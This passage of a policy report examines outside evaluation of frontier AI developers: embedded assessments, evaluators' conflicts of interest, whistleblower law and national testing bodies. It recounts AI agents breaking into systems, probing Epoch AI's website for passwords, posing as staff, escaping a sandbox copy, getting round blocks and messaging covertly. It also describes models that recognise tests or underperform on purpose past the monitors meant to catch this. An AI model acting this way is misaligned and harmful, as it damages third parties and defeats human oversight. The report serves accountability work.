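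They also want evaluators to be able to tell a government body when a company's internal bodies fail to act. They treat this as an extension of their basic scheme because it might discourage companies from taking part voluntarily. They do not specify how serious a concern must be to reach each stage, so an evaluator who finds something like OpenAI's message board could spend days arguing about whether to take it to the company's board. The evaluators also could not stop a test themselves, so the scheme still depends on someone inside the company being willing to stop it.

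### The two pilots

METR carried out the first embedded assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. It found several previously unknown weaknesses in how the company monitored its internal agents, and Anthropic fixed one of them in less than a day. METR considered at least one weakness very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems, which is direct evidence that some problems are best found from inside. The second pilot was at OpenAI, where Wijk and colleagues investigated the Hugging Face breach.

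| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | One METR employee | Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research |
| Duration | Three weeks | Six days, after a plan for two |
| Purpose | Look for weaknesses before an incident | Explain agents' behaviour after an incident |
| Access | Part of the live system that monitors internal agents | Transcripts of agents' activity, and answers from staff |
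| Main limits | Covered only some monitoring; METR's public account does not mention testing whether alerts reached the right people | No direct access to infrastructure data; heavy reliance on AI to read the records |

Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators at OpenAI could not query the model involved. They presumably mean the unreleased prototype, since the investigators could use GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the prototype, the investigators could not rerun the situation with small changes to see what made the agents attack.

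The pilots show that a few people can learn a lot quickly when a company cooperates. They provide much less evidence about continuous assessment, because both were short and neither involved a company refusing a request for months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed to hosting evaluators on an ongoing basis, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also promised employee-like access. The security controls that confine agents failed in the Hugging Face breach, but as far as Charnock and colleagues know, nobody has yet tried an embedded assessment of such controls.

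### Why a clean result proves little

Evaluators who get an agent past a developer's safeguards have found a real weakness, even if they missed others, but a failed attempt may mean either that the safeguards are strong or that the evaluators lacked time, skill or access. As Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence.

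Evaluators can easily miss rare behaviour. Anthropic's three break-ins turned up among more than 141,000 test runs. If each was a single run, an evaluator who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. The evaluator would have needed to read about 29,000 runs for an even chance. Monitors can narrow the search, but then the result depends on how good the monitors are.

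A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. During one stage of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reports that Google's latest model also shows much more of this awareness than before, although the evidence is mixed on how much it affects the results. Models can also hide what they can do. OpenAI found that when Astra was told to underperform, it could evade even monitors designed to catch this. The finding doesn't show that Astra habitually underperforms on purpose, but an evaluator who sees only a low score can't tell whether the model was unable or unwilling to do better.

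Anthropic's automated tests missed severe misalignment in a model the company calls "Hacker-Opus", which had a strong drive to get high scores. When researchers gave the model a simulation of the Hugging Face attack, it was very willing to take part. The researchers knew to try that scenario because agents had already carried out the real attack, but evaluators looking for a new kind of failure have no past incident to guide them.

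The design of a test also limits what it can find. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and sent them questions as a user would. That approach can show whether a model gives out dangerous information, but not what an agent will do when it has tools, several hours and a task it can't finish.

### Harm caused by evaluations

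Giving agents tasks they cannot complete honestly can be dangerous for outsiders. In October 2026 the evaluation company Trajectory Labs tested whether agents would break rules in that situation. It told them to obtain the official answers to nonexistent maths problems, supposedly from FrontierMath, a test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to give up. Trajectory identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not independently confirmed this.

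On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website for administrator passwords and test records. Epoch noticed and set up a hotline for the agents to message its staff. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, in three hours Epoch received 487 messages, some from agents posing as its employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had planted. Trajectory discovered the activity by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

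The two organisations agreed to continue on a copy of the website. On 23 October, some agents realised it was a copy and found their way back to the real one. When Trajectory blocked them, they found other routes. The agents also used a shared store of software packages as a message board, much as OpenAI's agents had done before the Hugging Face breach. From 26 October, Epoch knowingly took part in further tests with internet access. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory suspended all its safety tests on 2 November.

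Nobody was hurt, and Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents accessed no private data. Both organisations published accounts on the same day in November, although no regulator had required them to. The reporting laws in California, New York and the EU apply to developers, so an evaluator may have no duty to report a test that goes wrong.

Trajectory acknowledged that it had not asked Epoch's permission and had relied too much on the model's built-in safeguards, as Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports. Its account also describes a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. It now advises evaluators to use fully isolated environments even for tests unrelated to cybersecurity. IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控* adds that Trajectory is drafting safety standards for such tests because the field has no common standards.

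Epoch proposed three minimum standards, which *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) summarises as informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. Monitoring would probably have made the most difference on 20 October, because Trajectory could have stopped the agents within minutes instead of learning what they had done from their transcripts. Consent would have spared Epoch the surprise, but it did not prevent the escapes three days later, when Epoch had agreed only to tests on a copy.

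Consent also can't protect organisations drawn into a test by accident. In a test that the evaluation company Irregular ran for OpenAI, the environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, and an invented target had the same name as a real website. The model attacked the real site, treating it as part of the exercise. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to the same fault in one test scenario. When a handful of evaluators serve the whole industry, one configuration error can affect several developers. The commentary therefore proposes that evaluators record each run's configuration, so that they can tell clients months later whether a newly discovered fault affected them.

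Government testers face the same danger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs at the UK's AI Security Institute in July.

Isolation would prevent most of this harm, but it can make a test less realistic. Some of Trajectory's agents recognised the copied website, and a model that knows its surroundings are fake may behave differently from one doing real work. Embedded evaluators can avoid part of this problem by reading transcripts of agents' ordinary work, which requires no staged test and adds no risk to anyone's website. But they would see a rare and dangerous behaviour only after an agent had tried it.

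## Who appoints, pays and restricts the evaluator

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI decided who would investigate its agents, which weeks they would study and what non-public information they would have to leave out. METR and Redwood's findings still embarrassed the company, so their work had some value despite this control. But OpenAI set these conditions even though it had the most to lose from a bad finding.

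### How a developer can influence its examiner

A company can influence an evaluation through its choice of evaluator, without bribing anyone. Suppose three honest evaluators judge the same evidence differently, and would report a serious weakness in 20%, 40% and 60% of cases. A developer that always hires the first will look safer than one that always hires the third, even if both are equally safe. Evaluators who want more work will also notice which competitors get hired again, and may become more lenient as a result.

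Refusing a fee removes only part of this pressure. An evaluator that studies unreleased models still needs the developer's permission to see them, and may need free computing time to test them.

The developer can also control what the evaluator publishes. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI offers every assessor payment or free use of its models, which some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. However, assessors need its written approval to publish. Under the extracts, an assessor's own findings about an unreleased model are OpenAI's confidential information, and one extract makes the terms of the contract confidential too. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect secrets and check facts, but an assessor bound by these terms could not freely tell readers how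 the contract had limited its report.

A later pilot had similar limits. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public received a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's statement.

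### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence that this conflict of interest changes results comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. Under the existing rules, plants that were likely to pollute heavily had to hire and pay a private auditor each year. The auditor measured the pollutants in the plant's air and water, and the regulator received the report.

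The researchers took 473 plants and randomly moved about half of them to a new system, with four changes:

- Plants no longer chose their auditors, who were allotted to them at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

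Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, which are fine solids such as soot. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful about the plants that had not hired them, so a lack of skill or equipment cannot explain the difference.

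The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the differences between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. They had a reason to, since the regulator could order a plant to close.

Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, they could not tell how much each one contributed. Their auditors also had an easier task than AI evaluators do. Someone else can remeasure a chimney's emissions with the same equipment, but no standard instrument measures whether a model would deceive its developer.

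### Which remedies could work for AI

A central fund would be the easiest change to copy because it works with any number of evaluators. Developers would pay a levy into the fund, which would pay evaluators a fixed fee. The fund would also have to cover computing, since METR and Redwood used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models while investigating the breach.

Random assignment is harder with so few qualified evaluators. If three could do a job and one had a conflict of interest, only two would be left to draw from. A draw would still stop the developer from picking the more lenient one, but evaluators also specialise, and an expert in agents' behaviour could be assigned to study a model's internal workings. A regulator could instead choose evaluators by skill and let the developer object only on stated grounds, such as a security risk.

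Repeat checks need a second team, but it can be small. It could reread a random 5% of the transcripts the first team examined, which would be particularly useful where evaluators rely on AI to read for them. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, wrote that the AI agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. National testing bodies could supply the second team if they were free of political pressure themselves.

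Paying for accuracy would be the hardest to transfer because it requires a right answer to compare with, and for many questions about AI nobody has one. A second team could plant known faults in a monitoring system and score evaluators on how many they found. But paying for every fault would encourage evaluators to report trivial ones. Gujarat avoided this problem by rewarding readings close to the repeated measurement, whether they were high or low.

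### The evaluators in 2026

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous, secure assessments. The same organisations therefore appear repeatedly. METR, for example, has examined Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring and the Hugging Face breach, and has a further agreement with OpenAI.

People also move between evaluators, companies, funders and governments. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, advises California on its frontier AI law and argues that the state needs to strengthen its AI evaluation system. Its contributors include an employee of the evaluator Transluce. Since working on it, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, two the funder Coefficient Giving, and one the California office that receives incident reports. Nothing about this is improper, but a rule that barred everyone with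 a recent connection to a developer would exclude much of the available expertise.

METR is a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2024 it announced about $17 million in funding through the Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors. It does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, which makes it less dependent on the companies it examines. But some of its donors give because they fear an AI catastrophe, and a critic could reasonably ask whether that encourages alarming conclusions. Publishing the evidence would be the best way to address this concern, which is another reason why developers' redactions matter.

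Other evaluators are businesses, including Irregular and Trajectory Labs, whose tests went wrong in 2026. Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*. It also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Commercial income lets an evaluator hire more people than donations might, but it makes it awkward to criticise a developer that could become a large customer.

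Goodfire, which develops tools for studying how models work internally, has a more unusual potential conflict of interest. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned the offer down, according to a report in The Information relayed by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI has since chosen Goodfire as an assessor.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

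OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, two months after Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents. The lawsuit gives OpenAI's lawyers a strong reason to care about what assessors put in writing.

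Apollo Research will have the largest announced team, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo has already worked with OpenAI to test OpenAI's training against this behaviour, so it knows the subject well but will partly be assessing methods it helped to examine.

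METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This is useful but closer to consultancy than to independent evaluation.

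Transluce has published the clearest terms. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it says its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce will take no payment, but OpenAI will cover computing costs. OpenAI must also approve each team member. Transluce can ask for more access and will publicly report any access OpenAI refuses. It keeps editorial control, though OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

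Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. This restriction could hide the most important findings. One of the two models in the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype. If Transluce found a similar danger in another prototype, only OpenAI and its board committee would see the evidence.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview, although Apollo may suggest others. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors have no access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff exchange messages. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it, such as a claim that nobody read a certain alert, unless OpenAI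 formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo would find it hard to prove a breach of this agreement, because it would need to know what the withheld information contained.

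These agreements do not give evaluators the access that Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It has agreed with Transluce to plan a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company has the final say on much of the investigation and has set different terms for each assessor. Its objection is fair about access, but less so about conclusions, which the assessors write themselves. The new terms are better than those in the contracts OpenAI published in 2025, because Apollo and Transluce can explain their restrictions to readers.

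As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. More access would not fill this gap, because it comes from the choice of what to assess. An audit would check compliance, which was the main purpose Anthropic's chief executive gave for embedding evaluators.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR.

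OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, recounts that the Wall Street Journal's sources said the three fired researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

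The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He said it gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believed he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, but he denied sharing its intellectual property. In a joint letter, the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Wang had also told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

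The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, and it may have legal reasons not to. The researchers say they never received the details of the accusation, which would make it hard to rebut. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against someone else.

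Whatever the reason, other employees now know that three colleagues who worked with outsiders on safety lost their jobs. An engineer who is unsure whether METR may see a document has more reason to withhold it. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. With such rules, employees would know what they could share, and OpenAI could point to the exact rule that someone had broken.

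### Legal protection for staff who speak up

California's SB 53 gives some protection, but mainly for reports to authorities. It forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

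An outside evaluator is not on that list. If an employee told METR about a broken monitor and OpenAI dismissed her for it, SB 53 would probably not protect her, though it might if she had told the attorney general. The threshold of catastrophe is another obstacle, because an engineer who had seen agents leaving one another messages in May 2026 could have been worried without having reasonable cause to expect mass deaths. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened the safeguards.

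Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff, but it is of limited use to an engineer in San Francisco. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report AI security weaknesses or violations to regulators or Congress.

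A law could close the gap by adding approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients. Evaluators already sign confidentiality agreements, so an employee who tells them a secret creates much less risk for the company than one who tells a newspaper. The law would also have to override contract terms like Apollo's, because an employee cannot speak in confidence if the evaluator must first involve her employer.

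### Who would control the new arrangements

Several laws, bills and pledges would make outside examination more common. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to independently audit their compliance with the bill's rules on safety frameworks. Charnock and colleagues quote the requirement as "annually retain a third party", which lets the developer choose the auditor.

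An early version of SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself in lawsuits over injury or damage. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires. It would also let the public report an auditor's misconduct to the agency.

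The White House accord is voluntary. Reuters reports that its six signatories agreed, at a meeting with the administration's task force, that by 31 December 2026 each would have an outside auditor and an in-house team checking the safety of its models. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review their compliance.

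| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who sees the report? | What follows a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The developer, as the auditor's client | Evidence that the developer has broken state law |
| California SB 813 (early version) | The developer, among bodies the state has approved | The developer | The certifying body; the state receives summary reports | Loss of certification and of its advantage in court |
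| California AB 1405 | The audited company, among enrolled auditors | The audited company | The audited company | No new penalty for the company; the bill regulates auditors |
| Anthropic's pledge | Anthropic | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Anthropic decides |
| OpenAI's agreements | OpenAI | OpenAI provides computing and workspace; Transluce takes no fee | OpenAI; the public after redaction; the board's safety committee in Transluce's case | OpenAI decides |
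| White House accord | The developer | The developer | The developer; its board committee reviews compliance | No legal penalty |

None of the six takes the choice of evaluator away from the company. The two California bills limit the choice, which could exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors, but a developer could still look for the most lenient auditor on the list. SB 813 would give it more reason to do so, because a certificate would also save it money in court. The state would then need to compare the certifying bodies' decisions, much as Gujarat's technicians repeated the auditors' measurements.

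Illinois's audit carries the firmest consequence because it tests compliance with a law. But developers write their own safety frameworks, so promising less may make the audit easier to pass. Auditors could reveal this by describing how demanding the framework is, as well as whether the developer followed it.

The accord has a similar weakness. The companies set their own standards for internal controls, and they must hire their auditors a month before those standards are due. An auditor hired in December may have to start without a settled standard, unless the company finishes early. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, but the assessments under those agreements study particular models and tests, and would not show whether OpenAI's controls meet a standard it has yet to adopt.

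## Review between national authorities

A government testing body does not depend on developers for fees or contracts, so it avoids some of the pressure that private evaluators face. However, it answers to a government that may want favorable results for the country's most valuable companies. Testers from another country can check its work if they have similar skills and can examine the same models. Few countries have testers who meet both conditions.

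### The British and American testing bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American centre now called CAISI both began as "AI safety institutes" around the time of Britain's AI summit in November 2023. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both have found weaknesses that OpenAI had missed. In September 2025 OpenAI credited the American centre with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day, and the British institute with reporting more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

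CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Place in government | Science and technology department | Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements, and a role in the new federal testing framework |
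| Publication | Publishes research, test methods and a report on trends | Stopped publishing model assessments in June 2026 |
| Power to stop a release | None of its own | None of its own |

CAISI still has advantages that money can't easily buy. Most frontier developers are American, and the centre can work with US intelligence agencies that know how foreign hackers operate.

The centre has had an unstable year, though. In April the administration hired a former Anthropic researcher to lead it and forced him out within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, is now also its acting director. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. The White House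 also had it remove an announcement of planned work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The centre continued to test models internally.

White House control then became more direct. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

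Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that working closely with the president's advisers could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but an informal arrangement makes interference harder to detect because there may be no record of who asked for a change.

UK AISI isn't independent of politics either, since it is part of a government department and works for ministers. Its advantage is that it publishes much of its work. If a minister softened a published finding, researchers could compare it with their own results, but nobody outside the US government can do this with an assessment that CAISI doesn't publish.

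### The unpublished American framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, instructs a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for testing models before release. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days beforehand. The government does not have to disclose how it assesses the models, and in August the White House said it would not publish the details.

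Taking part is voluntary, but developers may feel they have little choice. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) recounts that while officials were designing the framework, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. OpenAI also restricted GPT-5.6 to selected customers for two weeks. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer, calls the result a licensing system whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration.

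There are good reasons to keep some of the framework secret. Published test questions could end up in developers' training data, and attackers could learn which weaknesses the government does not look for. A columnist at Semafor argues that the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private for attack and defence. He also thinks there is little to hide yet, because the science is too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe. If there is little to hide, however, publishing the framework would also do little harm.

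Secrecy already harms developers and their customers. A developer cannot prepare for a standard it has not seen. Each week of delay is expensive because a developer earns back much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release. De Mooy says about 100 organisations have had access to restricted models, but the government has not published how it chose them. A hospital without access does not know how to qualify.

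De Mooy points out that export controls have long combined secret methods with public rules. For decades the US government published the strength of encryption that required a licence but kept its assessment methods classified. She wants it to publish the capabilities that trigger a review of an AI model, a firm time limit for the review and the possible outcomes, along with annual figures on how many models it reviewed and how long each review took. The government could publish all of this without revealing the test questions to developers.

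Publishing the rules would also help other governments. If CAISSI privately concludes that a model is safe enough to release, Australian officials cannot tell whether the model passed a demanding test or an easy one. Close allies may receive the details through intelligence channels, but most countries will not. Semafor cites a Politico report that the framework would cover only the most capable models from US developers, so a foreign model of similar ability would need a different reviewer.

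### Joint testing

In a joint test, authorities agree on a model and a set of tasks, run the tasks separately, compare the results and trace any differences to choices each team made. The main forum for joint tests is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which countries set up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

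| Exercise | Participants | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October and November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages |
| Multilingual and cybersecurity test, final multilingual report June 2025 | All members except the US, according to that report | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 cybersecurity tasks for agents |
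| Agent test, July 2025 | All members except the US | Whether agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks |

The pilot used tests so easy for current models that the scores were of little use for judging Llama. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes accepted this because its members wanted to learn how to run a test together. Experts from the three countries met weekly and documented their choices. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reports that small differences in method could change the results, as could techniques for making a model run more efficiently. For example, if a model answers "$1,200" and the answer key has "1200", one team's software might mark it correct and another's wrong, so their scores would differ for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

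*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025) found that the strength of a model's safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and that automatic graders sometimes disagreed with human ones. Korea AISI noted that translations were imperfect and scoring was subjective. If a model gives more dangerous answers in Kiswahili than in English, its safeguards may be weaker in Kiswahili, or the translator may have made the question sound more innocent. The teams need native speakers to tell these explanations apart.

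Some differences between two countries' test results are due to chance. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 40 tasks, and two countries each run the set once. Their totals would differ by five or more tasks almost a third of the time, even if both teams did everything identically. Running the set ten times in each country would shrink the typical gap in success rates by about two-thirds, but it would cost ten times as much.

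Agents are harder to compare because the result depends on the tools, time and number of attempts each team allows. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025) therefore focused on methods. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

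In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice, which covers how to choose tests, compare results, get the best performance out of a model and keep logs. It is mainly for independent evaluators, but it also addresses the problems that the pilot exposed. However, if countries all use the same test, they will all miss whatever that test misses, even though they can catch one another's mistakes in running it. Authorities would learn more by repeating one test exactly and then letting each team examine the same risk in its own way.

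These exercises still fall far short of a second opinion on an unreleased frontier model. The first two used models that anyone could download, so no country had to ask a developer or another government for access. The British and American tests of 2024 came closer, but only because the developers had agreed to give both governments access.

### Peer review of regulators

Joint testing can show that two teams reached the same result, but not whether an authority has enough staff, acts on its findings or gives in to political pressure. Aviation and finance have systems for checking these things that don't rely on goodwill alone.

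#### Aviation's audits of states

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has run compulsory audits of its member states since 1999. It examines whether a country can oversee its airlines and airports. The audit covers the country's laws, its inspectors' qualifications, how it grants licences and whether it corrects the problems it finds. The country first answers a detailed questionnaire. Auditors then visit to check the answers against records and interviews, and ICAO scores the country by the share of requirements it meets. The country must submit a plan to correct its failings, which ICAO monitors.

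If auditors find that a country is letting an airline operate below minimum standards and that this creates an immediate risk, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern". The country gets a short period to fix the problem before ICAO publishes the warning.

This happened to Thailand in June 2015, after an audit that January. Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai airlines, and in December the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating. Thailand created a new aviation authority and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017. The audit clearly led to reform, but ICAO cannot ground an airline itself, and other countries' restrictions made the audit expensive to ignore. The case doesn't show how many accidents the reforms prevented, or whether countries under less commercial pressure respond as well.

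#### Financial crime

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, reviews how countries fight money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its assessors are officials such as regulators, prosecutors and police from other countries. They check the reviewed country's laws against 40 recommendations, then visit to judge whether the laws work in practice. Member governments discuss the draft and adopt a final report, which FATF publishes. A country with serious weaknesses may go on a public "grey list" while it carries out an agreed plan.

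The evidence that review changes conduct is better here. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that countries on FATF's list were more likely to pass laws against terrorist financing, partly because banks and investors treated listed countries as riskier. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

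In 2022 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to enforce them effectively. Governments may learn to satisfy the assessors without catching many more criminals.

#### What reviewers would examine in AI

Peer reviewers of CAISI would ask who can change its findings, how many people can run a difficult test, and why it stopped publishing. Reviewers of UK AISI might ask what happens when a company refuses it access, and reviewers of the EU's AI Office could examine how quickly its staff act on incident reports. The reviewers wouldn't need model weights or trade secrets to answer these questions.

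However, reviewers would need a standard to judge the authority against. ICAO checks countries against detailed rules that governments negotiated over decades, while AI authorities do not yet agree on their role. The AI Office enforces a law, but the British and American bodies mainly test models and advise. A first review could use a short list of requirements common to all three, such as secure handling of secrets, protection from interference and a record of what happened after each serious finding.

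Countries would also need a reason to submit to review. The EU could provide one by accepting another country's test results only if that country's authority had passed a review. Developers would benefit as well as governments, because they could avoid repeating the same test in several places. A country whose authority failed could keep testing models, but its developers would have to undergo further tests to sell in the EU.

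### Alert channels

Joint tests and peer reviews take months, which is too slow when an AI agent is already inside another country's computers. Governments need a faster way to warn one another, like the one they have had in nuclear safety for 40 years.

#### The nuclear notification convention

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening. By September, governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect in October and now has more than 120 parties.

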